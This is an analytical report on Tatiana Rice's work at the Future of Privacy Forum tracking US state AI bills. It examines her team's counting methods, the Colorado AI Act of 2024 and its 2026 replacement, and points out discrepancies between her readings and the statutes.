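# Tatiana Rice's analysis of US state AI legislation

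## Rice's role and how her team selects and counts state AI bills

Tatiana Rice is a lawyer who analyses American legislation on artificial intelligence (AI) for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit organisation in Washington. According to her FPF staff profile, *Tatiana Rice*, she is Senior Director for U.S. Legislation and leads the organisation's work on state and federal bills and regulations. She came to FPF from the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, where she led the work on biometric compliance (the rules on data such as fingerprints and face scans) and helped corporate clients with privacy compliance, lawsuits and investigations. She has a law degree from Washington University.

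Companies provide most of FPF's funding. The public *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) contains a subset of FPF's bill tracking, and FPF members can get the full set. FPF says it does not typically support or oppose bills, though critics dispute its neutrality.

State AI bills share a vocabulary. *Automated decision-making technology* (ADMT) is technology whose output people use in decisions about other people, though the exact definition varies by law. A *consequential decision* affects a person's access to things like work, housing, credit, education or health care. The Colorado AI Act, passed in 2024 and replaced in May 2026 by the Colorado ADMT Act, defined a *high-risk AI system* as one that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. A *developer* builds or substantially modifies a system, and a *deployer* uses it on people. *Algorithmic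 discrimination* is the use of an AI system in a way that unlawfully treats or affects a legally protected group differently. A neutral-looking practice has a *disparate impact* if it hurts one protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. A *duty of care* requires reasonable precautions rather than banning a result outright. An *impact assessment* is a written review of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. A *patchwork* is a set of differing state rules for the same conduct, and *preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law.

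### Which bills enter the count

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, October 2025) shows the method of Rice's team most clearly. It tracked 210 bills from 42 states in that year's sessions, while other trackers put the total above 1,000. The count is the joint work of Rice and her then colleagues at FPF, Justine Gluck and Beth Do.

The count falls from 1,000 to 210 because Rice's team includes only bills that could directly or indirectly affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. The team leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing, updates to criminal statutes, and bills focused on areas like elections, housing, agriculture, workforce investment and public education, because these are less likely to put direct obligations on AI companies. It keeps bills about government agencies where the requirements are likely to reach private vendors. For instance, if a state lets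 its agencies buy only audited software, its suppliers will have to commission audits.

This rule suits a company lawyer who wants to know what a client may have to comply with, but it is less useful to a political scientist, since a legislature can do a lot about AI that doesn't affect vendors. The exclusion of housing is awkward because high-risk laws include housing decisions among the consequential decisions they cover. Under the stated rule, a bill that covers only landlords' software could be left out, while a general bill that covers landlords among others would be counted.

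Trackers that use nearly the same test can also produce different lists. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) covers bills that "directly or indirectly affect private-sector AI developers and deployers", but leaves out government use, insurance, deepfakes and several other subjects. Excluding government use alone would remove close to a third of FPF's 210 bills.

### Four themes, and rates that do not add up

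The team assigns each bill to a theme by its primary focus:

- Use- or context-specific bills regulate AI in particular settings, such as health care or hiring. Illinois HB 1806, for example, bars licensed therapists from using AI beyond defined support tasks.
- Technology-specific bills regulate a kind of system, such as chatbots, generative AI or the most powerful "frontier" models. Maine's LD 1727 requires businesses to disclose that a customer is talking to a chatbot.
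- Liability and accountability bills settle who answers for harm, or create defences and "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.
- Government use and strategy bills cover agencies' own AI, task forces, new regulators and public investment.

A small "miscellaneous" group consists mainly of comprehensive bills. Government use and strategy accounts for about 30% of the 210 bills, which leaves roughly 147 that regulate industry directly. The table shows how those bills divide by theme, with the reported enactment rate and the number of laws listed for each.

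| Theme | Share of bills that regulate industry | Stated share of the theme's bills enacted | Laws listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use or context | 41.9% | 15% | 9 |
| Technology | 29.4% | 24% | 10 |
| Liability and accountability | 23.8% | 26% | 8 |
| Miscellaneous | 5.0% | none given | 0 |

These rates do not fit the headline figure of 20 laws from 210 bills, or about 9%. Applied to 147 bills, they imply about 29 laws. The figure of 147 is itself uncertain. In the report's supplement, Gluck and colleagues report that 76.2% of the bills, or 160, have industry obligations, and the shares in the table correspond exactly to 67, 47, 38 and 8 of those 160 bills. Applied to 160 bills, the rates imply 31 laws.

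Double counting probably accounts for most of the surplus, though FPF doesn't explain it. The supplement lists enacted bills by theme, and those lists contain 27 entries but only 20 separate bills. Utah's HB 452, on mental health chatbots, appears under all three themes. California's SB 53, AB 853 and AB 489, Montana's SB 212 and New York's S 6453 each appear under two. The shares of introduced bills sum to 100%, so each introduced bill has only one theme. A law can therefore count once in the denominators but up to three times in the numerators, which makes the rates too high. The supplement doesn't explain the remaining two to four implied laws.

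The 9% has a different fault, because the 20 laws exclude those solely about government use while the 210 bills include such proposals. If both counts cover only bills that regulate industry, the rate is 20 out of 160, or 12.5%. The report's introduction adds to the confusion by describing most of the enacted 9% as dealing with government use or state investment, although a note excludes measures focused solely on government use from the 20.

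FPF doesn't give the total number of the 210 bills that passed, but its table of sponsors, which includes government laws, splits the enacted bills into 40.5% Republican and 59.5% Democratic. No total below 37 can produce those percentages, so at least 37 of the 210 bills passed, or about 18%, twice the headline rate.

The report also counts a bill as "enacted" once it has passed both chambers, whether or not the governor has signed it. The web summary, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), uses the more precise phrase "enrolled or enacted". When the report came out, governors had signed eleven of the 20 bills, and nine in California and New York were still waiting. The law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists at least one of those nine as vetoed, California's AB 1064, on children's use of companion chatbots. At most 19 of the 20 bills therefore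 became law.

### High-risk bills and the split by party

Bills on high-risk AI and ADMT made up 11% of the 210, or about 24 bills. Gluck and colleagues report that 19 of them never moved past introduction and that five advanced "beyond one chamber". That phrase overstates their progress. The supplement shows five such bills that passed at least one chamber without becoming law, but only Virginia's HB 2094 passed both, before the governor vetoed it. California's SB 420 and AB 1018, New York's S 1169 and Connecticut's SB 2 each passed one. Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 only after narrowing it from a broad high-risk framework to something closer to a transparency bill.

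By FPF's reading, no state created a new standalone law on high-risk AI in 2025, but some added such duties by amending existing laws. Connecticut's SB 1295 amended the state's privacy law to require impact assessments of automated decision-making technology and to let consumers review the results of automated decisions. Gluck and colleagues also file Utah's SB 226 under high-risk AI, although it narrowed an existing rule. Businesses there now have to disclose generative AI only in interactions that people might rely on for significant decisions, such as financial, legal or medical ones.

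The labels have the opposite effect on Montana's SB 212. The law follows Colorado's formula by requiring a risk management policy for AI that is a substantial factor in consequential decisions, but it applies only to critical infrastructure facilities. FPF files it under both critical infrastructure and liability. Someone who classified it by its definitions could say that one state did pass a narrow high-risk law that year.

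The party figures also depend on which bills are counted. Democrats sponsored 75.2% of the 210 bills and Republicans 24.8%, but Republicans sponsored 40.5% of those that passed. Part of this difference comes from the government bills, which made up 43.4% of the bills Republicans introduced and 26.5% of those Democrats introduced. Among the 20 laws that regulate industry, the supplement names six Republican and thirteen Democratic sponsors, and one law was part of New York's budget. Republicans therefore sponsored 30% of these laws, not far above their share of introductions. The figures also changed over time. Before California's legislature finished its session, FPF had found that closer to three quarters of enacted measures were Republican-led.

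### Rival counts, and the picture in 2026

Other counts of 2025 state AI laws are far higher than 20. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by the government-relations firm MultiState, counts 1,208 bills and 144 laws. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, gives 159 laws, from the count he directs at New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

Much of this disagreement is about scope. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), 81% of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 contained no mandates for private AI companies. If that figure is based on MultiState's list, as it appears to be, about 27 of the 144 laws did contain such mandates, which is much closer to FPF's count of 20. A speaker who warns that companies face 144 new state AI laws may therefore have nearly the same laws in mind as one who says they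 face about 20.

The counts of bills are harder to reconcile. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) listed 1,033 AI bills for 2025. When Gluck and colleagues sorted that list, they found 295 bills with obligations for industry and 685 without, which leaves 53 unaccounted for. Their own list has 160 with such obligations. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that NCSL tracked 589 private-sector bills in 2025. So the number of 2025 bills aimed at industry is 160, 295 or 589, depending on who sorts them and whether "private-sector" means that a bill concerns companies or that it binds them. FPF's exclusion of subjects like housing and elections may account for some of the difference between 160 and 295, but the published tables do not show how much.

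FPF does not appear to have published a 2026 edition of the report by early December 2026. Gluck and Rafal Fryc, not Rice, compile its public count for 2026, which covers only chatbots. In March, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, plus three federal proposals. A later version of the tracker, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), counted about 126 bills in 37 states.

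The inclusion rule is stricter than the one for 2025. Gluck and Fryc count only bills that explicitly define chatbots or apply only to them, and they leave out broader AI bills that might cover chatbots indirectly. Their table includes only those that have passed a chamber. One version of the table lists 16 signed laws, four of which were also among the 20 in the 2025 report.

The number of chatbot bills grew more than tenfold, from eight or nine in 2025 (3.8% of FPF's chart of bill categories) to 126 in 2026. Some of that growth may come from classification, because the 2025 scheme sorted bills by primary focus and could place a bill on therapy chatbots under health. But classification can hardly account for an increase this large, and Babwah Brennen, counting separately, also found more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in 2026 and 14 enacted by 1 July.

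According to the same author, states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states with at least one new AI law had fallen from 39 to 29. Lawmakers were turning towards chatbots while passing slightly fewer AI laws overall. FPF's public tracker shows the surge in chatbot legislation but not the fall in the total.

Some 2026 counts measure little more than legislators' attention to AI. By 20 March, NCSL's tracker held over 800 bills from 44 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, released its own survey on 1 December. Jones (2026) gives no total of bills in the announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence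 Regulation This Year*, but writes that nearly every state with an active session introduced AI legislation and warns of fragmented requirements for companies. The number of states introducing bills is weak evidence of such fragmentation, because a state is counted even if its only bill dies in committee, and companies have to comply only with bills that pass.

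## How Rice reads a law on high-risk AI: the Colorado AI Act of 2024

The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, and legislators later postponed its start date of 1 February 2026. In May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The 2024 law still matters because Rice uses it as the model for reading other states' bills on high-risk AI.

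Rice analysed the Colorado AI Act with Keir Lamont and Jordan Francis, two colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, July 2024) explains the law provision by provision, and *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, September 2024) compares it with proposals elsewhere. Rice's own opinion is clearest in *Colorado Makes History with the Nation's First Comprehensive AI Act* (Rice, 2024), an essay she wrote alone a week after the signing. She called the application of 1960s civil rights laws to modern AI "murky" and welcomed the Act as a way to fill the gap, though she allowed that it "may not be perfect". FPF did not formally endorse the law, but in its statement on the signing, *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, it described a framework that could support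 "both functionality and consumer protection".

### Which systems the law covered

Rice and colleagues found that most states borrow the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Colorado law's coverage depended on two terms in its definition of a high-risk system, "substantial factor" and "consequential decision". Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a consequential decision had "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident got education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms.

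Both FPF papers add commas to the statute's description of a decision's effect, quoting it as "material, legal, or similarly significant effect". The commas make the phrase nearly identical to the wording of AB 2930, a California bill that did not become law. They also mean that a material effect is enough even if it is not a legal one. This would change the outcome of few cases, but any new bill that copies the definition should take it from the statute. AB 2930 also had a longer list of covered areas, including utilities, criminal justice, adoption and voting.

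Colorado excluded from its definition of high-risk AI systems intended for a "narrow procedural task" and some that only detect patterns in past decisions. It also listed technologies such as calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters, but excluded them only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A tool that met that condition was already outside the definition. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that critics might find the list redundant, and suggest that the sponsor wanted clarity and the support of stakeholders who feared an overbroad law.

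The list also included chatbots, if an accepted use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The brief treats this as a possible incentive for companies to adopt such policies. The incentive would have been weak, because a chatbot lost the exclusion if it was a substantial factor in a decision, whatever its policy, and didn't need the exclusion otherwise.

### How much the AI had to contribute

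Rice and colleagues call the AI's role in the decision the most debated and difficult question for state lawmakers. They distinguish three thresholds:

- "Facilitating" a decision is the lowest. California's privacy agency first used "facilitate human decisionmaking" in draft rules, then raised the test to "substantially facilitate".
- "Substantial factor" is the middle one. It first appeared in Connecticut's SB 2 and passed from there into Colorado's law.
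- "Controlling factor" is the highest. California's AB 331 introduced it in 2023 without defining it.

Industry representatives object that the lowest threshold could cover calculators, Excel spreadsheets and scheduling software. An interview scheduler facilitates hiring in a sense, but it doesn't decide who gets the job.

Civil-rights groups object that a company could escape the highest threshold by having a person rubber-stamp the output. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a non-profit that works on digital civil rights, made this case in testimony on an early version of the Connecticut bill. It argued that vendors almost always describe their tools as aids to human judgement, so a disclaimer in the marketing material could take a product outside the law. A company that decided its tool was not a controlling factor would not have to disclose the tool, so nobody outside the company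 could challenge that decision. The group also pointed out that civil rights law generally applies to any decision influenced by an impermissible factor, and proposed covering every system that "makes, or assists in making" a consequential decision.

The middle threshold was a compromise that industry found unclear and civil society groups thought protected too little. In Colorado a substantial factor had to meet three conditions: an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it was "capable of altering the outcome". The FPF papers summarise these conditions but leave out the statute's next sentence, which extended the term to any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer that was "used as a basis" for the decision. It did not have to be the main basis. On that wording, Colorado's test was closer to the lowest threshold than its name suggests,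 since a score that a loan officer weighed among ten other things could qualify.

New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence on how such tests work in practice. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), employers that use one must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

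Rice and colleagues cite these figures alongside the civil-rights objection to narrow thresholds. The figures are consistent with that objection but do not prove it. Employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool is in scope, so the researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law and how many had no covered tool. The Center for Democracy & Technology had predicted a similar problem. Colorado's test was broader, but companies still made the first judgement about whether it covered their own systems.

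Weak enforcement may also have contributed. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement for July 2023 to June 2025, and the city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even full compliance might not have helped applicants much. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the study's partners, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

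### Who owed which duty

Most state privacy laws apply only to companies above a certain revenue or volume of data. Colorado's AI law had no such threshold and divided its duties by role.

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination from "the intended and contracted uses" | Reasonable care against any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination |
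| Internal work and documents | Give deployers information on the system's uses, training data, limits, testing and safeguards | Run a risk management programme, review each system every year, and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification |
| Public statement | Types of high-risk system on offer and how the developer manages the risk of discrimination | Types of high-risk system in use, how the deployer manages the risk, and what information it collects |
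| Report to the attorney general | Within 90 days of learning that a system has caused, or probably caused, algorithmic discrimination | Within 90 days of discovering that a system has caused it |

Both FPF papers apply the phrase "intended and contracted uses" to developers and deployers, but the Colorado General Assembly applied it only to developers. So if a lender repurposed a marketing tool to screen loan applicants, the lender would owe a duty of care for that use, but the tool's developer might not.

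Rice and colleagues justify the division between developers and deployers by what each company can see and control. A developer knows how it trained and tested the system but often has no access to it once a customer is using it, while a deployer sees the results but may know little about the design. A deployer took on a developer's duties as well as its own if it deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination.

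Industry resisted the requirement that developers report discrimination, which went further than the Connecticut bill. Rice and colleagues describe the industry's argument that developers are not in a good position to find out what their customers' systems are doing. They add that it may be hard to distinguish bias against a single person from an illegal pattern of disparate impact against a group.

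A separate section required companies to tell consumers that they were interacting with AI unless this was obvious. The brief applies this requirement to "any entity" with a consumer-facing system. But the statute names "a deployer or other developer", and defines a deployer as someone who uses a high-risk system. A shop that only rented an ordinary customer-service chatbot was arguably neither a deployer nor a developer, so the requirement may not have applied to it.

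### Rights and exemptions

Deployers had to notify people before using a high-risk system to make a consequential decision about them, and explain in plain language what the system was for. If the decision went against the person, the deployer owed three more things:

- a statement of the principal reasons, including how far the AI contributed and what data it processed from which sources
- a chance to correct inaccurate personal data
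- an appeal, with human review where "technically feasible", unless an appeal was not in the person's best interest, for instance because delay might endanger life

Rice and colleagues expected companies to ask the attorney general what "technically feasible" and "best interest" meant.

The September report contrasts this right of appeal with a right to opt out, which lets a person refuse an automated decision in advance. Most state proposals include only one of these rights. Colorado chose the appeal, but required deployers to tell people about their existing right under its privacy law to opt out of profiling. The Center for Democracy & Technology had asked Connecticut for an opt-out, partly because a disabled applicant may know beforehand that an automated test will not assess them fairly.

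Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need a risk management programme, an impact assessment or a public statement if they did not train the system on their own data. They still had to use reasonable care, give notices and offer appeals. The Colorado General Assembly also set two conditions for the exemption that the brief omits. The business had to keep to the uses its developer had disclosed, and it had to pass on to consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had given it.

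Rice and colleagues question whether headcount is a good measure of risk. A sponsor of the Connecticut bill defended the exemption by arguing that small firms have few resources and often buy off-the-shelf products. But the Federal Trade Commission had recently acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using off-the-shelf AI without adequate testing or monitoring. AB 2930 exempted deployers with fewer than 25 employees from impact assessments only if their tools also affected fewer than 1,000 people a year.

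The Act also deferred to existing regulators by exempting insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms, banks under equivalent supervision, and systems that a federal agency had approved. It exempted health-care providers for AI recommendations that a clinician must act to implement and that are "not considered to be high risk". According to the brief, this phrase may or may not mean the same as "high-risk" elsewhere in the Act. Companies could also withhold trade secrets, which civil society groups attacked as a loophole, though a deployer that did so had to tell the consumer and give a basis for withholding them.

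### Reasonable care instead of a ban

Rice and colleagues use Colorado's law and California's AB 2930 to compare two models for dealing with algorithmic discrimination that had emerged by September 2024. The California bill would have prohibited companies from using or supplying a tool if an impact assessment "identifies a reasonable risk of algorithmic discrimination". Earlier versions went further and barred deployers from using any tool that resulted in discrimination. The later version was easier to comply with, but it gave companies a reason not to look too hard for risks of discrimination, since the ban applied only once the assessment had found one.

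Colorado required companies to use reasonable care. The authors infer that the law would probably not impose strict liability, under which a company is liable for a discriminatory result however careful it was. An enforcer would instead ask whether the company's precautions were proportionate, given the circumstances and industry standards. Industry representatives supported this approach in principle, while consumer advocates worried that it departed from civil rights standards.

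The Act's two protections for defendants support the inference. Suppose the attorney general had sued a lender over a system that scored loan applicants:

1. The lender could show that it had met the deployer's duties and any rules the attorney general had issued. The court would then presume that it had used reasonable care.
2. The presumption was rebuttable. The attorney general could still win by proving, for example, that the lender had ignored clear warnings about the scores.
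3. If there had been a violation, the lender could raise an affirmative defence. It first had to show that it had discovered and cured the problem through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review.
4. It also had to show that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The statute names those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization, and allows equivalents. The burden of proof was on the lender.

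The presumption of reasonable care suggests that liability under the duty of care depended on how careful a company had been, since the presumption would otherwise have little purpose. This reasoning doesn't extend to the law's other requirements. The requirement to complete an annual impact assessment, for example, had no general exception for companies that had made a reasonable effort. A company that missed the assessment violated the law even if its system had treated everyone fairly, though the affirmative defence might still apply.

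According to the September report, companies have 30 days to cure a violation under the Connecticut and Colorado frameworks, but Colorado's law as signed contains no such deadline.

### The dispute over disparate impact

The Act defined algorithmic discrimination in terms of "unlawful differential treatment or impact", which Rice and colleagues said appeared to cover both intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

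Polis disliked the second part. He signed the bill "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), and asked legislators to reconsider "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* quotes that passage and argues that statistical patterns alone would have been enough to count as discrimination, and that this added legal risk for anyone building or using AI in the state.

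According to Rice and colleagues, civil-rights advocates, data scientists and the federal regulators of the time replied that a rule against AI discrimination must cover disparate impact. A lender may not intend to discriminate but still use a model that has learned to penalise postcodes where mostly one ethnic group lives, and a test of intent would miss that harm.

Reason's description also leaves out a step. According to the September report, a disparate impact is not unlawful in itself under existing law, so statistics can start a case but do not settle it. In employment cases, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology, a worker first shows that a selection practice has an adverse impact for a specific job at a specific employer, and the employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

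The word "unlawful" in Colorado's definition therefore matters a great deal. The July brief suggests that it may have been meant to clarify existing civil rights law without expanding it. If so, disparate impact would have counted only where another law already prohibited it, and Polis's objection is much weaker. The brief leaves the question open, and the Act did not explain how a court should apply the word.

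Some critics on opposite sides wanted to avoid a separate discrimination rule for algorithms. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, asked Polis to veto the bill and argued for stronger civil rights laws that would apply equally online and offline. The Center for Democracy & Technology had urged Connecticut to use existing definitions of discrimination, because a new one could lead to conflicting standards for people and algorithms. Part of its objection was that the Connecticut bill didn't define "unjustified". Colorado's law used "unlawful" instead, but kept a separate definition of discrimination.

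### Why an audit is not an impact assessment

Rice and colleagues distinguish audits from impact assessments, which lawmakers often treat as the same thing. An audit tests a system against particular metrics, usually for accuracy or for bias between protected groups. An impact assessment is the broader review a company uses to decide what to do about the system. An audit might find that a model approves one group less often than another, but it would not establish whether there is a good reason for the gap or whether the company should stop using the model. They conclude that an audit usually needs to be paired with an impact assessment.

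They also doubt that auditing methods were ready for a mandate. Local Law 144 requires auditors to compute "impact ratios", which compare the rates at which a tool selects or scores different groups. If it selects 30% of one group and 21% of another, the ratio is 0.70. Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in civil rights practice, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Critics of the law say its statistics can be unreliable and may diverge from that rule. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

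Colorado required impact assessments but did not prescribe a test for bias. Rice and colleagues present this as flexibility that avoids New York's problem, and report the objection that it lets companies declare their own systems fair. The Center for Democracy & Technology had asked Connecticut to require independent assessors, citing vendors that published misleading assessments. Colorado limited the flexibility somewhat by also requiring deployers to review each system every year to ensure that it was "not causing algorithmic discrimination". A large lender probably could not do that without measuring outcomes.

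### Enforcement and the questions left open

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so individuals could not sue. Consumer and civil rights organisations generally oppose this restriction, while industry favours it for fear of excessive litigation. The attorney general could require a company to hand over documents within 90 days, write rules on most of the main duties and decide which additional risk frameworks qualified. Rice and colleagues thought this last power might give Colorado's attorney general a leading national role in setting AI standards.

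The brief ends with three questions about how the Act would work alongside civil rights law. The first is whether the attorney general could bring two discrimination claims over the same conduct, which the brief says could raise double jeopardy concerns. Double jeopardy ordinarily applies to criminal punishment, so a company facing two civil claims would more likely have objected to paying twice for the same wrong.

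Another question is whether a company sued under civil rights law could defend itself by pointing to its compliance with the AI Act. The Colorado General Assembly had largely answered this by providing that the presumption of reasonable care and the affirmative defence applied "only to an enforcement action brought by the attorney general". In a civil rights suit, a company could not have relied on either protection, though it might still have offered its assessments as evidence.

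Nothing in the Act's text appears to prevent people from using what companies disclosed under it to bring their own civil rights claims. The Act preserved existing claims, and a rejected applicant would have received the statement of reasons directly. Impact assessments would have been more revealing but harder to get, because deployers did not have to publish them and copies held by the attorney general were exempt from Colorado's open records law.

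## How Rice compares a law with its replacement: Colorado's 2026 revision

Attempts to amend the Colorado AI Act stalled in 2025, both in the regular session and in a special session that Governor Jared Polis called in August, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and sponsor of the 2024 law, then proposed a delay that moved the start date to 30 June 2026. Polis convened a working group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement before that date.

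In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 law in court as unconstitutional, and the federal Justice Department intervened. The suit led to a stay of enforcement, but only because a replacement law was likely, so it did not settle whether the 2024 law was constitutional.

Rodriguez's replacement bill, SB 26-189, became the Colorado ADMT Act. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* gives 15 May, apparently by mistake.

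In *SB 189*, Rice compares the two laws in a chart she made herself. It sets the old provision, the new one and her analysis side by side, with section numbers, so readers can check each conclusion against the text. Checking is worthwhile because the chart describes the bill before it became law, and some entries match neither the bill nor the Act. FPF's post covers the same material and also explains why the changes happened. Those explanations are best attributed to FPF rather than to Rice.

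### What the revision removed, kept and added

Rice finds that the new law drops the old one's "substantive governance measures". Developers and deployers no longer owe a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, and they no longer have to report such discrimination to the attorney general or publish statements about their systems. Deployers no longer need a risk management programme or impact assessments. The new law also drops the presumption of reasonable care, the affirmative defence and the general duty to tell consumers that they are dealing with AI, though a separate 2026 Colorado law on chatbots restores part of that duty.

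Several duties to inform people remain in reduced form. Before using the technology, a deployer only has to disclose the use and explain how to find out more. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) allows a deployer to do this with a prominent public notice near the point of interaction.

The 2024 law already limited the rights to explanation, correction and appeal to adverse decisions, though Rice also describes this limit as new. Her column for that law lists them under "Adverse Decision Rights". The explanation has become narrower because the old law required the principal reasons for the decision, whereas the new one requires a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's role in it. Under the new law, a rejected applicant could learn that a score counted against them without learning why the score was low.

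Rice notes that deployers now owe people a right to human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", where the old test was technical feasibility. Deployers may therefore owe a review less often. But the new Act also specifies what a review must involve. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output.

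The revision adds a three-year record-keeping duty, a 60-day period to cure violations, and a section on who is liable when a decision breaks state anti-discrimination law. Courts are to divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, documented or marketed, and that the product materially influenced the decision.

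Rice overstates the new limits on indemnification clauses, in which one company agrees to cover another's losses, when she writes that the bill prohibits contracts containing them. The Act voids a clause only where it would protect a party from damages for its own discriminatory acts or omissions, and it does not affect insurance. It also lets a developer keep its protection if the customer used the product in an unintended way and the developer had met its documentation duties. The restriction applies to developers and deployers alike, though FPF describes it only as stopping deployers from shifting liability to developers.

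### Why the scope is not simply narrower

Rice compares the scope of the two laws and finds that the new one covers a narrower set of systems and potentially a broader set of decisions, with fewer exemptions.

Under the old test, an AI output had only to be capable of altering a decision. The revision requires that the output be used to "materially influence" the decision and that the technology process personal data. Rice's chart defines "materially influence" as being a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision, but leaves out the other half of the definition, which is that the output must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The threshold is therefore somewhat higher than it appears from the chart, though an employer that sorts applicants by score would easily meet it.

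Arnold & Porter point out a change, not discussed in the chart, that broadens the law. The 2024 law covered AI systems, which infer how to produce their outputs. The new one covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output for use in decisions about people, so an old-fashioned scoring formula could count. This supports Rice's reluctance to call the law simply narrower, but it weakens her finding that fewer systems are covered.

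Rice first points to the phrase "relates to" in arguing that the new Act covers a broader range of decisions. A decision now has to relate to someone's access to, eligibility for or selection for a covered area, whereas the old law required it to have a material legal or similarly significant effect. According to FPF, Rodriguez had taken the older phrase from the Colorado Privacy Act, and the governor's office moved away from that wording when it drafted the replacement. The difference may be small in practice, because the new Act excludes low-stakes and routine decisions.

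Rice also reads the new law as adding decisions that delay or alter access, and as applying more explicitly to data-driven pricing. In the Act, though, "delay" and "alter" are part of the clause on prices, pay and other terms, which covers a decision only if it is reasonably likely to limit, delay or deny access, or to alter it fundamentally. The 2024 law covered significant effects on cost directly, so the new law doesn't clearly cover more pricing decisions, even though it is more explicit about them. If an algorithm charged one tenant noticeably more without putting the flat out of reach, the old wording was arguably the better fit.

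Rice notes that the revision removed exemptions for AI-enabled video games, public-interest research, and companies working under federal standards or contracts, among others. New exemptions cover advertising, tools that summarise information, and routine academic administration. The chatbot exemption now applies only if the product is not marketed or intended for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids that use. This gives makers of general-purpose chatbots a practical way to stay outside the law, which the 2024 wording hardly did.

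### Where the chart and the Act disagree

Rice concludes that both laws cover the same areas, including legal services, but the new law dropped legal services, as Arnold & Porter report. The Colorado General Assembly lists seven areas: education, employment, residential property, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. A law firm that uses software to choose its clients therefore has no duties under the new Act for that choice. The introduced version of the bill, to which the chart links, has the same seven areas, so a late amendment doesn't explain the error. FPF's post repeats the mistake.

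The claim about employment is harder to judge. Rice writes that the bill "does appear to limit" coverage to hiring, while FPF states outright that it does. Their reading presumably rests on the phrase "employment or an employment opportunity that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", since promoting an existing employee doesn't create such a relationship.

But the rest of the Act suggests that it also covers decisions about existing employees. Its definition of "consumer" includes employees as well as job applicants, its definition of a consequential decision includes decisions about compensation, and an adverse outcome can be one that "terminates" an opportunity. These words would have little effect in employment if only hiring counted. The phrase about an employer-employee relationship makes more sense as a way to exclude independent contractors. Law firms that advise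 employers also read the Act broadly. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) lists tools for promotion, pay, discipline and termination as potentially covered, and Ogletree Deakins includes pay and promotion. An employer that relied on the FPF reading could miss most of its obligations to existing staff.

If the Act contains no such limit, the mistake would also undermine part of FPF's account of the politics, because the post explains the limit to hiring as a likely compromise between industry and advocates.

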